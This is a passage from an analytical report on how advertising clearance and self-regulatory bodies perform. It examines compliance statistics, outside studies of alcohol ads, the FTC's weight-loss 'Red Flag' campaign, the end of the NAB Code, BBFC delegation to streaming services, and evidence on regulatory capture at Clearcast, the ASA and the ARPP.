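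The reported figures are much better in France. The ARPP's *Rapport au Parlement* gives compliance rates for 2025 of 99.8% among 7,079 food ads and 99.5% among 4,854 cosmetics ads, or about 14 and 24 breaches respectively. However, the ARPP is largely assessing its own work, because it maintains the rules, advises advertisers on them, gives opinions before broadcast and then counts the breaches. As far as the published totals show, the figures also cover media other than television. Still, the ARPP does find breaches when they are common, as in the same report, where it puts compliance among social media influencers at only 84%.

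A compliance rate also depends on how narrow the check is. In April 2024, after rulings against airlines, the ASA monitored 140,000 airline ads and found five that did not comply, according to Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). The rulings had just shown airlines specifically what to avoid. The ASA later studied Instagram and TikTok posts, and Gordons' *ASA and CAP Publish 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that 34% of the ads the ASA identified did not disclose that they were ads. Neither figure can be used as the breach rate for ordinary television commercials, which a reviewer has to check against the whole code.

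### What outsiders see in cleared ads

Researchers at the University of Manchester asked people outside the regulatory system to judge alcohol ads that had passed it and had recently been on television. In *Do UK Televised Alcohol Advertisements Abide by the Regulator's Rules*, French, Searle and Alston (2014) report that 373 adults each watched one of seven ads and answered questions based on the broadcasting code's alcohol rules. Of these participants, 75% saw at least one breach. The researchers recruited them at the city's main railway station. Barbuti (2014), in *Public perceive alcohol adverts breach regulatory code, research finds*, notes that the sample matched the population in age and sex but may have included too few people from rural areas, poorer households and ethnic minorities.

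Lloyd, Cameron and colleagues (2020), in *Do marketing and alcohol treatment/public health experts think televised alcohol advertisements abide*, then put the same seven ads and questionnaire to 50 experts, half from marketing and half from public health or alcohol treatment. Each expert assessed all seven ads, and they saw at least one breach in 83% of the 350 assessments. A Captain Morgan rum ad did worst, with 94% of experts seeing a breach. An ad for the liqueur Disaronno, in which a voice reads out a cocktail recipe while the ingredients appear on screen, did best, but 60% of the experts and 49% of the public still thought it broke a rule.

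Studies abroad have reached similar conclusions. Lloyd and colleagues describe a study by Babor and colleagues in which 15 public health professionals rated between 35% and 74% of 289 American alcohol ads as violating the beer industry's code. In Australia, Jones and Donovan gave eight marketing academics nine alcohol ads that the country's complaints board had found compliant, and the academics saw breaches in seven. Online, where ads rarely go through clearance, 82% of a small sample of alcohol brands' Facebook ads broke at least one guideline, according to the review *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*.

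The British studies' method could have produced many false breaches. The questionnaire had 36 statements about an ad, and a participant who ticked "agree" or "strongly agree" for any one of them recorded a breach. If a participant wrongly agreed with each statement 4% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.96³⁶, or 77%, of ratings of ads that broke no rules would record a breach, which is close to what the researchers found.

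However, the results for individual rules suggest that carelessness was not the main cause. The experts recorded a link between alcohol and illicit drugs in only 1% of assessments, and none of the ads seems to have contained one. If 1% is roughly the rate of careless agreement per statement, carelessness would produce a breach in about 30% of ratings, not 83%. The experts' answers also clustered on two rules. In 57% of assessments they thought the ad implied that alcohol could change a person's mood, physical condition or behaviour, or act as nourishment, and in 55% that it contributes to popularity or confidence. The public's answers clustered on the same two rules, and the two groups' rankings of all 15 rules were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

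Lloyd and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the questionnaire is valid. It does show that people reliably notice the same things in these ads, but both groups answered the same questions, so any bias in the wording would affect both. Noticing a theme is also different from deciding that an ad has broken a rule about it. In its 2006 survey, for example, the ASA considered a Carling lager ad that showed starlings gathering into a flock, followed by the word "Belong". Some viewers complained that it presented beer as a route to popularity or a cure for loneliness. The ASA decided that the ad associated the brand with conviviality, which the rules allow, and did not suggest that drinking would make anyone popular. A railway passenger ticking a box, with no knowledge of earlier rulings, could reasonably have decided otherwise.

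How the two sides combine individual opinions matters at least as much. Lloyd and colleagues counted every assessment in which one person saw one breach, whereas the ASA's executives had to be unanimous. If a panel of five people shared the experts' views and decided independently, all five would pick the most-cited rule about 6% of the time (0.57⁵). Adding up the chances of unanimous agreement on each of the 15 rules gives about 20%. This is a rough illustration, because real panel members talk to each other and some ads are worse than others. But even with no difference in training or sympathy for advertisers, changing the counting method could cut a breach rate from 83% to somewhere near 20%.

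The experts also had less relevant expertise than the label suggests: 38 of the 50 spent no more than a fifth of their working time on alcohol, and all 25 of the marketers worked at universities. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which early contacts suggest further participants, and everyone worked in the north-west of England. The public health experts saw more breaches per ad than the marketers did, but the marketers were just as likely to see at least one. Averaged over the seven ads, 85% of marketers and 82% of public health experts did so. Dislike of alcohol ads among the public health experts therefore can't explain the headline result.

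French (2014), in *The problem with alcohol advertising*, finds the compliance rate of over 99% in the ASA's later surveys implausible, because the ASA gave few details of its method, published outside peer-reviewed journals and had a conflict of interest in grading its own system. The complaint about method is weaker for the 2006 and 2007 surveys, which explain how the panels worked. French's better evidence is an analysis of four alcohol producers' internal marketing documents, prepared for a parliamentary inquiry. By French's account, the documents showed that companies deliberately aimed for prohibited themes such as social and sexual success. If so, the people at the railway station often saw a message that the advertiser intended, and the reviewers had let it through because the ad only hinted at it.

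Surveys that do not give people a list of possible breaches find less concern about ads. In research for the ASA, Ipsos MORI (2012) found that 16% of adults could recall being personally offended by an ad in the past year. The Drum's *ASA research finds ‘hard hitting’ charity and public service ads causing concern* (2012) reports that the public's views on ads that had recently drawn complaints were broadly in line with the ASA's decisions. Offence is narrower than breach, though, and many of the people interviewed said they ignored ads when they could. Such viewers will notice less in a rum commercial than people answering 36 questions about it.

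### From breaches to upheld rulings

Much of the gap between the measures comes from what has to happen before a breach becomes an upheld ruling. The rate of upheld rulings is the product of three things:

upheld rate = b × c × u

Here b is the share of approved ads that break the code, c is the chance that such an ad attracts a complaint, and u is the chance that the ASA then formally upholds it. The upheld rate equals the breach rate only if every breach draws a complaint and the ASA formally upholds every one.

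If the 3.6% from the alcohol surveys applied to all of the roughly 30,000 television ads that Clearcast approves in a year, about 1,100 would break the code. In 2025 the ASA received complaints about 3,840 television cases. If each case concerned a different approved ad, 13% of approved ads drew complaints, and if ads in breach drew them at the same rate as the rest, about 140 of the 1,100 would have reached the ASA. It upheld complaints in 15 rulings, so u, the share of those 140 breaches that it upheld, is about 11%. Multiplying 0.036 by 0.13 and 0.11 gives the observed rate of 0.05%.

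In this example, about one breach in 73 ends in an upheld ruling, but that figure depends almost entirely on the breach rate used in the calculation.

| Source of the breach rate | Breach rate (b) | Share of breaches that would end in an upheld ruling (c × u) |
|---|---|---|
| ARPP, food ads | 0.2% | 25% |
| ARPP, cosmetics ads | 0.5% | 10% |
| ASA, television alcohol ads | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| French and colleagues, public | 75% | 0.07% |
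| Lloyd and colleagues, experts | 83% | 0.06% |

None of these rows is a proper estimate for British television. The ARPP's figures come from another country, the ASA's alcohol samples are nearly 20 years older than the 2025 rulings, and the last two rows are based on seven ads. Alcohol ads are also subject to many rules about mood and suggestion that do not apply to most other products. The ASA upheld a complaint against one of the 63 television ads in its 2006 survey, for a drink called Vodkat. That is 1.6%, many times the rate for television ads in general, even in 2011. Either alcohol ads break the code more often than most, or their breaches are more likely to end in a ruling. If they break it more often, 3.6% is too high for television as a whole.

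The estimates of c and u are even less reliable. An ad that runs every night has more chances to draw a complaint than one that runs twice, and a quietly misleading price claim may attract no complaints at all. Some complaints are about the time an ad appeared, and others are about ads that Clearcast approved in an earlier year. In u, an informal settlement counts the same as no action by the ASA.

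A fair guess is that trained reviewers with time to look again would find breaches in 0.2% to 4% of approved television ads, or 60 to 1,200 ads a year, compared with 15 upheld rulings. The outside ratings probably should not be used to set that range, since they measure how often one person sees a forbidden theme. They are better evidence that ordinary people read the alcohol rules as forbidding much of what the ASA and Clearcast allow.

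Outsiders can check rules about times or numbers without arguing about what an ad implies. *Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements* found no alcohol ads on free-to-air television in Japan during the hours when the industry's rules forbid them, but almost 30% of ads for alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic drinks ran in those hours. Under the industry's standards, companies should treat these drinks like alcohol, but the standards don't restrict when they can be advertised.

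Ads also break rules that set a numerical limit. American alcohol companies had agreed not to advertise where more than 30% of the audience was underage. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* found that, in a 2010 sample of programmes popular with young people in 25 large markets, almost a quarter of the alcohol ads ran where the underage share exceeded that limit. Broadcasters know when an ad will run but have to predict who will be watching, and the audience for a national programme varies from city to city.

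### Standards that move over time

All these measures compare ads with the standards of the time, which change. Some changes are deliberate, such as the alcohol rules of 2005. Standards also shift because the code requires the ASA to judge offence by what society currently accepts. Ipsos MORI's figure of 16% in 2012 was a little below the 19% in a similar survey ten years earlier, but either milder ads or more tolerant viewers could explain the drop.

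Another problem is drift, in which reviewers gradually become more lenient or more strict without anyone deciding that they should. Critics have long suspected this of American film ratings, but the available figures on smoking in films are weak evidence for it. In *Tobacco Use in Top-Grossing Movies*, 17% of Universal's films rated PG-13 (with a warning to parents of younger children) contained tobacco in 2010, against 86% of its R-rated films, which under-17s may see only with an adult. By 2018 the figure was 38% for both. This apparent convergence rests on only one PG-13 film with tobacco in 2010 and five in 2018. Universal's PG-13 share also fluctuated in between, from 67% in 2014 to 18% in 2016, and among independent companies the PG-13 share fell from 55% to 40% over the whole period. Even a steady rise would not have shown that reviewers had become more lenient, since studios may have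 changed the films they made.

A clearance body could detect drift in its reviewers' decisions by mixing old scripts, with the dates removed, into their current work and comparing the new decisions with the original ones. Counting upheld rulings can't reveal this drift, because the ASA discusses each review of its rulings with Clearcast and Radiocentre so that all three interpret the code in the same way. This makes decisions more predictable for advertisers, but if all three became more lenient together, the number of upheld rulings would stay low or even fall.

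### Refusals that nobody checks

There is no comparable measure of wrongful refusals. The closest statistic is that 14.2% of the ARPP's broadcast opinions in 2025 were not favourable, but this doesn't show how many of those decisions were wrong. The ARPP would have made no wrongful refusals if all of those ads broke the rules, but nearly 400 if a tenth of them complied. The ASA's surveys and the Manchester studies can't be used to estimate the rate because they cover only ads that reached the public.

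Courts have reviewed a few refusals. In one case, the radio clearance centre refused a radio ad from a Christian broadcaster and a Christian publisher because it judged the ad political. English (2012) reports that the High Court upheld the refusal in 2012 and ruled that the advertiser's opinion about whether the ad was political did not matter.

In May 2016 the High Court held that Clearcast's decisions are not open to judicial review, the procedure for challenging public bodies. Diomed Direct had brought the case after Clearcast refused to clear its ad for Prevasore, a lip treatment that European rules classed as a medical device. The company argued that its European certificate for the product allowed it to repeat the claims on its packaging without further proof. Clearcast consulted an independent dermatologist and would not clear the ad without more evidence. The judge reasoned that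 Clearcast "exercises no statutory/public law power", and that the use of private arrangements for a public purpose was not enough to change that (Osborne Clarke, 2016).

The judge also rejected Diomed's other arguments, including the claim that the refusal was irrational. The decision therefore got some outside scrutiny, though a rational refusal can still be wrong. CMS's *Clearcast not subject to judicial review* notes that advertisers can no longer use the threat of judicial review to bargain. They might still be able to claim that Clearcast was abusing a dominant market position, though CMS considers such a claim far from certain to succeed.

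As a result, Clearcast has more incentive to avoid wrongly clearing ads than to avoid wrongly refusing them. It reported its 13 upheld rulings in 2024 as an improvement on the previous year's 19, and it could lower the number further by refusing more borderline ads. That would hurt advertisers whose ads were acceptable, but no published figure would show it. Clearcast could measure wrongful refusals without much difficulty by giving 300 randomly chosen refused scripts to experienced readers who did not know the original decision. If those readers would have passed 30, the estimated rate of wrongful refusal would be 10%, with a margin of error of three to four percentage points.

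## Before-and-after evidence: what changes when screening is added, dropped or delegated

A breach rate among cleared ads doesn't show what clearance achieved, because nobody knows what the same advertisers would have run without it. Cases where the screening changed are more informative. In 2003 an American regulator asked the media to start refusing certain weight-loss claims. Two decades earlier, American broadcasters had dropped the code under which a central office reviewed commercials. More recently, Britain's film classifier has let streaming services rate their own catalogues.

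### Seven claims that could not be true

For years the Federal Trade Commission sued sellers of diet products one at a time. Its *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005) counts more than 100 such cases in ten years, but false claims remained common over that period.

The commission tried another approach in November 2002, when it asked ten nutrition and obesity scientists whether certain common claims could be true of any product sold without a prescription, such as a pill, cream, patch or body wrap. Overall, the scientists thought the claims were impossible on the evidence of the time. The commission's staff then drew up a list of seven "Red Flag" claims. Timothy Muris, the chairman, asked cable television companies in February 2003 and magazine publishers that October to refuse false weight-loss ads, though they did not have to comply. In December the commission released a guide for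 the media, which was also voluntary.

| Claim about the product | Ads making it in 2004 (of 293) |
|---|---|
| Users lose two pounds or more a week, for at least four weeks, without eating less or exercising more | 16 |
| Users lose substantial weight while eating unlimited high-calorie food | 11 |
| The weight loss is permanent, even after users stop taking the product | 13 |
| It causes substantial weight loss by blocking the absorption of fat or calories | 9 |
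| Users can safely lose more than three pounds a week, for over four weeks, without medical supervision | 10 |
| Users lose substantial weight by wearing it or rubbing it into the skin | 11 |
| It causes substantial weight loss for everyone who uses it | 13 |

To find out whether the appeal had worked, staff compared ads from February to May 2004 with ads from the same months of 2001. The 2001 collection included 98 ads for these kinds of product in print or on television or radio, where somebody could have screened them. Of those, 48 (49%) made at least one of the seven claims. In 2004, 45 of 293 (15%) did.

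Neither sample was random, and the commission warns that neither can be taken to represent weight-loss advertising in general. In 2001 the commission's staff and a coalition of health and business groups collected the ads without trying to make the sample representative. In 2004 a contractor took them from about 635 print titles, more than 90 local television markets and 26 radio markets. If both samples had been random, the fall of 34 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

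The 15% also depends on a check that could only lower it. After two coders had read each ad, the commission's staff reviewed the ads the coders had marked as making a Red Flag claim and decided that 19 did not clearly make one. Without that change, the 2004 figure would have been 22%. Staff did not review the ads the coders had not marked, so any claims the coders missed stayed out of the count. Even at 22%, the rate would have fallen by more than half.

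Comparing the same seven national magazines in both years avoids some of the sampling problems. Six of their 13 weight-loss ads made a Red Flag claim in 2001, and five of 34 did in 2004. The share fell mainly because the number of ads without such a claim rose from seven to 29. At the 2001 rate, about 16 of the 34 ads would have made one. The magazines may have rejected ads with such claims, or the new advertisers may never have intended to make them.

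The claim about losing two pounds a week without dieting or exercise accounts for all of the overall decline. Its share of ads fell from 43% in 2001 (42 of 98) to 5% in 2004 (16 of 293). By subtraction, the share of ads that made only other Red Flag claims rose from 6% (six of 98) to 10% (29 of 293). That rise may not be real, since staff had relied mainly on the two-pound claim to classify the 2001 ads and could have overlooked other claims. But the two-pound claim is also the easiest to disguise, because a copywriter can delete the number of pounds or weeks and still give readers much the same impression.

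The survey did not measure that kind of rewording, or how far advertisers had moved to the internet. The 2004 ads still made plenty of extravagant promises. A third of the ads said the product worked quickly, and 55 included testimonials from people who said they had lost at least 40 pounds. An ad could do either without making a Red Flag claim.

The survey also cannot show that the appeal caused the decline. The commission was still suing advertisers, and a federal ban on supplements containing the stimulant ephedra took effect in April 2004, halfway through the collection period. If sellers of ephedra products had made a disproportionate share of the impossible claims, the ban would have reduced the count whatever publishers did. The timing and size of the decline suggest that the appeal helped remove one blatant claim from the media that received it, but the case that it reduced deception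 about weight loss is much weaker.

The list was easy for publishers to use because the scientists had already done the hardest part of the review. A clearance reader normally has to obtain evidence, decide whether it supports the claim, and predict how viewers will understand the ad. A Red Flag claim is false for every product in the category, so the reader only has to recognise it. A newspaper's sales assistant can do that without a dossier or a consultant, and show the government's guide to an advertiser whose ad is rejected.

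The listed claims were sometimes hard to recognize, even though the list was so short. For 17 of the 19 ads that staff reclassified, the question was whether the ad promised permanent weight loss or success for every user, which advertisers can imply without stating. Coders also needed a definition of "substantial" weight loss. Where an ad gave an amount but no time period, they counted anything over 15 pounds. They also counted a loss of more than one clothing size or more than an inch around the waist, hips or thighs.

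Results also varied by medium. Red Flag claims appeared in 3 of 31 television ads and 15 of 127 magazine ads, but in 13 of 44 ads from newspapers and their advertising inserts. Outside companies prepare the inserts, which may give newspapers less opportunity to read the ads, though the samples are too small to confirm this.

The Federal Trade Commission later updated its guide under the name "Gut Check", again with seven claims, and asked publishers to share it with their sales staff. At the same time, it announced settlements in four more weight-loss cases.

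### Screened and unscreened media in France

The 2001 collection also included direct mail, email and websites, where no publisher could screen the ads, but the 2004 collection left them out. If the commission had collected them again, it could have checked whether false claims fell only in media where someone could refuse an ad.

The ARPP's own compliance figures for 2025 were 99.8% for food ads and 84% for influencers. Television food ads normally go to the ARPP before broadcast, while influencers can publish without prior review, so the gap of almost 16 percentage points looks like the effect of clearance.

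Differences between the advertisers could also explain the gap. Food companies that advertise on television usually have lawyers, an agency and a brand to protect, while an influencer may work alone and never have read the code. Influencers can also break the rules by leaving off the label that marks a post as advertising, a mistake that is hard to make in a commercial break. The food figure also appears to cover more than television, so it does not isolate screened ads.

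A better comparison would follow the same advertisers across different media. The ASA's old alcohol surveys come closer to this because they covered a single industry. In those surveys, cleared television ads did no better than uncleared press, poster and online ads.

Compliance among influencers in France also rose without clearance, from 32% in 2020 to 90% in the first half of 2025 by the ARPP's count. During those years the ARPP monitored their posts and ran a training certificate, which 2,319 influencers held by the end of 2025, and France passed a law on influencer marketing in 2023. Any of these could have contributed to the 58-point rise, which is larger than the gap between food ads and influencers in 2025.

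The later fall from 90% to the full-year figure of 84% is harder to interpret. If both halves of the year had equal weight, compliance in the second half was about 78%. Influencers may have become more careless, or the ARPP may have detected more of their breaches. Its software analysed sound and video as well as text during 2025, and if it did more of this later in the year, it could have found breaches that an earlier check would have missed.

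### The end of the NAB Code

American television once had a central clearance office too. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) adopted a television code in the early 1950s, and more than two-thirds of stations subscribed to it. Wicks (1989), in *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter*, explains that the code's staff cleared commercials for national and regional advertisers. Their approval was almost as good as a network's, but each network still made its own decision.

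The code also limited the amount of advertising, which brought it into conflict with antitrust law, because competitors may not agree to restrict supply. The US Justice Department sued in June 1979. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) describes the rules at issue. They limited the minutes of advertising and other non-programme material in each hour, how often a station could interrupt a programme, and how many announcements it could run in a row. They also banned commercials of under 60 seconds from promoting two unrelated products. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene ruled that the two-product ban was illegal and left the other rules for a trial. The parties settled that July, and the court entered the decree in November.

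The lawsuit did not challenge the review of commercials for truth or taste, and the decree expressly left each broadcaster free to set its own advertising standards. Even so, NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reported broadcasting officials as saying that the settlement might eventually end all the code's restrictions, including those on content. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commercials unlimited* (1983) urged the industry to find a formal replacement for the code's enforcement bureau if the bureau closed. The NAB abandoned the whole code, which ended its central review of commercials. The networks took over most of the work, and local stations became more responsible for commercials that advertisers placed with them directly.

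Two other changes followed within five years. In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, stopped requiring stations to check the reliability of every prospective advertiser. In 1987 ABC, CBS and NBC cut back their standards departments to save money. Any change in stations' behaviour by the end of the decade could therefore have had several causes.

Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, concludes that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, and identifies measurable standards as one of five factors that may explain its success or failure. The NAB's limits on commercial minutes and breaks were among its easiest rules to measure, and the antitrust case removed them. Most stations were still observing them several years later, when Wicks's survey found an average of about 12 minutes of commercials an hour and only 18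 of 426 stations over the old limits. Stations had commercial reasons to limit advertising, because viewers dislike long breaks and advertisers dislike crowded ones, but they have much less reason to reject a misleading ad that viewers enjoy.

### How stations cleared ads afterwards

Rotfeld, Abernethy and Parsons point out in *Self-regulation and television advertising* that a station can refuse a commercial even if an industry code allows it. In *Self-regulation and Television Advertising*, Abernethy and Wicks describe the station as deciding whether an ad is acceptable for its audience, which is a different test from whether the ad is true.

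For the 1989 study, Wicks sent questionnaires to 769 commercial stations and received 476 usable replies. At 52% of the stations, the sales manager decided which ads to accept. Only 13 stations gave the job to a director of broadcast standards. Stations spent an average of about five hours a week on clearance, but a few large figures raised the average. Almost two-thirds of the stations that answered the question spent two hours or less, and the most common answer was one hour.

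An hour a week may be enough if most ads are harmless and a network or agency has already checked many of them. Managers told Wicks that few ads needed special attention. But an hour leaves little time to investigate an unfamiliar advertiser or read a scientific study, and stations were not well prepared for such work. About 43% had a policy on asking for proof of claims, 46% had one on medical products, and 40% usually consulted the Federal Trade Commission's publications. Only 66 stations kept most of their advertising policies in a manual, while 139 relied mainly on managers to pass them on by word of mouth.

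After the NAB Code was abandoned, 62% of stations still consulted it. Its written rules remained useful, but no central staff applied them consistently across stations. About 84% of managers had seen another station in the same market run an ad they had refused. The other station wasn't necessarily wrong, since managers also refused ads as a matter of taste. Many at the time would not run commercials for contraceptives.

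A simple calculation shows how separate decisions by stations change the outcome. The survey population was 870 stations in 213 markets, or about four per market. Suppose each of four stations correctly refuses 80% of the ads that break the rules. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts a given bad ad is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

A central body with the same skill would let through only 20% of the bad ads, but any ad it passed could run on all four stations. The average number of stations willing to carry a bad ad is therefore 0.8 under either system. Under the separate system, though, an advertiser has a good chance of finding one willing station and can spend its whole budget there.

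Real stations would agree more often than this, since some ads are obviously false and others are misleading in ways that any reviewer might miss. If all four always made the same decision, separate review would let through no more bad ads than central review. The true figure for stations of this skill would therefore be between 20% and 59%.

Separate review is much better at limiting wrongful refusals. If each station independently refused 10% of acceptable ads, all four would refuse only one acceptable ad in 10,000. A central body with that error rate would keep one acceptable ad in ten off every station. If each British channel had decided for itself, SodaStream might have found one willing to show its ad with the vanishing bottles.

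Wicks's survey can't show whether clearance got worse after the NAB Code ended. It relied on stations' accounts of their own practices, and there was no matching survey from before 1982. Wicks also points out that the Federal Communications Commission had not seriously enforced its policy on deceptive ads before deregulation, so stations may have been just as casual while the rules were in force.

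### Producers who rate their own material

An industry can keep a central body to set the rules and move routine checking to the companies that own the material. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives cinema films their age ratings, began to do this with Netflix in March 2019. It announced a year-long pilot in which Netflix would rate its own catalogue with an algorithm, and the BBFC would set the standards and audit the results (BBFC, 2019).

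Roseveare (2020), in *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content*, reports that Netflix staff still went through the entire catalogue and tagged sex scenes, violence and foul language. The algorithm used these tags to assign a rating. Digital TV Europe's *Netflix partners with BBFC to create algorithm for age rating content* (2020) gives the number of films, documentaries and programmes rated over two years as "more than 10,00", probably a misprint for 10,000. By December 2020, every film and television season on Netflix in Britain had a BBFC rating.

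The BBFC bases its standards on large surveys of public opinion. In 2024 it renewed for four years the arrangement that lets Netflix rate its own material, and it has since allowed Amazon's Prime Video to do the same.

HBO Max started with a more cautious version, in which an AI tool marked violence, nudity and strong language, and the BBFC's own staff reviewed the results and decided every rating. The BBFC says the work took six months and would otherwise have needed about 1,570 working days of staff time. Finishing in six months without the tool would have required 12 or 13 full-time staff. HBO Max was due to begin moving towards rating its own releases in 2026.

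Under one scheme for apps and games, official bodies do even less before release. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which several countries' ratings authorities set up together, gives developers a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and similar content when they submit a product to a participating online store. Software then applies each authority's rules to the same answers, so one game can receive different ratings in different countries. The developer gets these ratings immediately, without anyone at an authority having played the game. The authorities can check products later and correct the ratings.

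Both schemes separate describing the material from deciding its rating, which helps keep ratings consistent because the same description always leads to the same rating. But the description can be wrong. If someone at Netflix overlooks a violent scene, or a developer forgets to mention gambling, the software will correctly apply its rules to an incomplete description. An auditor who checks only whether the tags match the rating will miss the mistake, and would have to watch the film or play the game to find it.

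The BBFC's evidence for the success of the Netflix scheme comes largely from parents. In a BBFC survey published to mark the scheme's first five years, 96% said the ratings helped them decide what their children should watch, and more than three-quarters said the partnership gave them more confidence in Netflix's ratings. These answers show that parents value the ratings, but parents can find a rating helpful without knowing whether the BBFC would have chosen a different one. To measure agreement, BBFC staff would have to rate a random sample of titles without seeing Netflix's decisions and then compare the two sets.

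Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 titles and 200 of the ratings are wrong, or 2%. If auditors watch 500 titles chosen at random, they will find about ten of the mistakes. That sample is large enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, but about 190 mistakes will remain. If many of them came from a single bad rule in the algorithm, correcting the rule would fix those ratings at once, but someone would have to find the mistakes one by one if they came from scenes that taggers had overlooked.

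An audit of this size is a good check on the rating system but a poor one on individual titles. Whether it is enough depends on how much harm one mistake can do and how much the company gains from it. A 15 label on a film that should be an 18 may upset some families, but Netflix's income barely depends on the rating of any one title. A company selling a fraudulent diet pill depends on its false claim for almost every sale, so it would have every reason to answer no to every question on a form about the seven Red Flag claims.

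## Evidence of capture: who pays the reviewers and whom they favour

Reviewers may have reason to go easy on advertisers, because advertisers, agencies and broadcasters pay for most clearance, own some of the bodies that do it and help write the codes. A reviewing body is captured when its decisions systematically favour those it reviews or those who fund or own it. A single bad approval does not show capture. Clearcast misjudged the Sanex ad, but a reviewer with no ties to the industry could have made the same mistake.

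Capture could happen in four ways, each with its own signs. If money from the reviewed companies influences a body, it would treat members or large customers more leniently than outsiders who make the same claim. If ownership by companies that sell airtime influences it, it would refuse ads less often when airtime is hard to sell. An industry could also slant the code itself, in which case reviewers might apply it faithfully and the bias would appear only when somebody compared the code with the law or with independent advice. If an owner or a government applied pressure, decisions would change after the reviewers had made them, mostly in favour of whoever applied the pressure.

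Clearance bodies don't publish refusals broken down by customer or by the state of the airtime market, so outsiders cannot run the most direct tests for capture. They have to rely on what is known about governance and funding, one survey of American stations, a French government report and a well-documented dispute at CBS.

### Who pays and who governs

| Body | Who controls it | Who pays | Who writes the code it applies |
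|---|---|---|---|
| Clearcast | ITV, Sky and Channel 4 | Its owners and other broadcasters; agencies pay for faster or extra services | BCAP, with Ofcom's approval |
| ASA | A council of 12 decides cases; two-thirds have no advertising background | An industry levy | BCAP for broadcast ads, its sister committee CAP for others |
| ARPP | A board with 27 of 32 seats for advertisers, agencies and media | Members' dues (50.6% of €5 million) and other private income | The ARPP, advised by a joint council with outside members |

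Clearcast openly tells advertisers that it shares the broadcasters' "interest in getting ads to air". Its standard service is free for ads on its owners' channels, so an agency can't threaten to withhold a fee. A disappointed advertiser also can't switch to a rival clearance body, because there isn't one.

Agencies do pay Clearcast for a faster decision, whether or not it approves the ad. If each of the 5,133 fast clearances in 2024 had cost £660, the current price of the cheaper service, they would have brought in £3.4 million, or 27% of turnover. The real figure could be quite different, because one fee covers several stages of review and Clearcast may count each stage as a clearance.

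Copy Development, the service Sainsbury's used, creates a more awkward conflict because Clearcast sells advertisers advice on how to word a claim and later decides whether the claim may run. Staff may find it hard to reject a claim they helped write. Clearcast could check for this by comparing how often the ASA rules against ads that used the service and similar ads that did not. The ASA investigated the Sainsbury's campaign and did not rule against it, but that is only one case.

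The ASA's levy gives a single advertiser less leverage than a fee for each decision would, but it doesn't remove the industry's collective interest in a lenient ASA, since the companies it regulates still fund it.

In France, the ARPP's members paid about €2.5 million in dues in 2025. The government pays nothing towards the ARPP, so the rest of its income must also be private, presumably from fees for its services. In its activity report, the ARPP thanks its members for financial support that preserves its independence from public finances. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about government control of advertising, but it doesn't address control by advertisers.

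Funders can also weaken a reviewer by keeping it small, without influencing any decision. According to Lepetit, Bianquis and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution et régulation de la publicité pour une consommation plus durable*, the ARPP had about 30 staff, including nine legal advisers, and gave more than 50,000 pieces of advice in 2023. If those nine did all of it over 220 working days, each adviser handled about 25 items a day and had roughly 17 minutes per item. The ARPP's budget was then €4.3 million, against more than €10 million for its British counterpart. French companies were spending €34 billion a year on advertising, promotions and other commercial communications, or about €7,900 for every euro that went to the ARPP. Members may just want low dues, as members of any association do, but a small budget still leaves reviewers less time for each ad.

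### What French government inspectors found

Lepetit and colleagues worked for three government inspectorates, for finance, the environment and culture. The government had asked them how advertising could support more sustainable consumption, so they judged the ARPP mainly on environmental and health questions. Their December 2024 report supported the principle of self-regulation but found serious gaps in how the ARPP practised it.

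They considered the ARPP's environmental standards too low, partly because some only repeat what the law requires. They also criticised its reach, because it systematically checks television and on-demand ads before broadcast but online advertisers can choose whether to consult it. More than half of advertising spending is now online, and breaches of the ARPP's sustainability rules are most common there, at about 10% on average in recent years. Of all the ads that the ARPP and the state environment agency checked in 2023–24, 6.4% broke the rules, and that rate had risen since 2012.

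Complaints after publication did little to fill the gap. The ARPP's complaints jury issued 88 decisions in 2023, but the inspectors judged them symbolic at best in their effect because few people heard about them. In 2025 the jury received 685 complaints and published 60 opinions.

France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, sat on the ARPP's joint council from 2008 until it walked out in 2020. The ARPP and the council both published replies. The inspectors thought environmental groups were very unlikely to return, and in May 2026 the board seat reserved for them was still empty. A family association and a group representing people with obesity held the other two civil society seats. Neither representative was on the executive committee, which consisted of the president, a former government minister, and seven people from the industry.

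This is good evidence that the industry governs the ARPP, but weaker evidence that the ARPP's reviewers favour the industry when they judge ads. The inspectors did not report that members were treated more leniently than non-members, and they called the checks on television ads useful and effective. They also rejected proposals for a wholly public authority, which they expected to be expensive and no more certain to work, and which might lead companies to stop cooperating. They preferred to write the ARPP's role into law and have Arcom, the French broadcasting regulator, supervise it.

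The ARPP defends its model in its 2025 activity report, arguing that soft law is more effective and adaptable than overly bureaucratic rules. It points out that it updated its food rules and worked with France's financial regulators on a new version of its crypto-asset rules. It also cites its high compliance rates and a 90% client satisfaction rate.

Satisfied clients are poor evidence of independence, since a lenient reviewer would have them too, and the compliance rates come from the ARPP itself. In 2022, Arcom found that 6.5% of the broadcast food ads it sampled did not comply with the legal requirement to carry health messages. The ARPP put breaches of its own food rules at 0.2% in 2025. Both figures could be right, because the rules and years differ, but the gap is large enough to justify Arcom testing a sample against the ARPP's rules.

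A better argument for the ARPP is that in 2025 it withheld a favourable opinion from about one in seven television and on-demand ads, which caused a fair amount of trouble for the members who pay for it.

### When the reviewer's employer sells the airtime

American stations are useful for studying ownership because so many of them reviewed ads separately. A station that rejects an ad may lose the sale, and the sales manager made the decision at just over half the stations in Wicks's 1989 survey. Wicks also used the 476 replies to test whether a station's market, profits or size was related to how it cleared ads.

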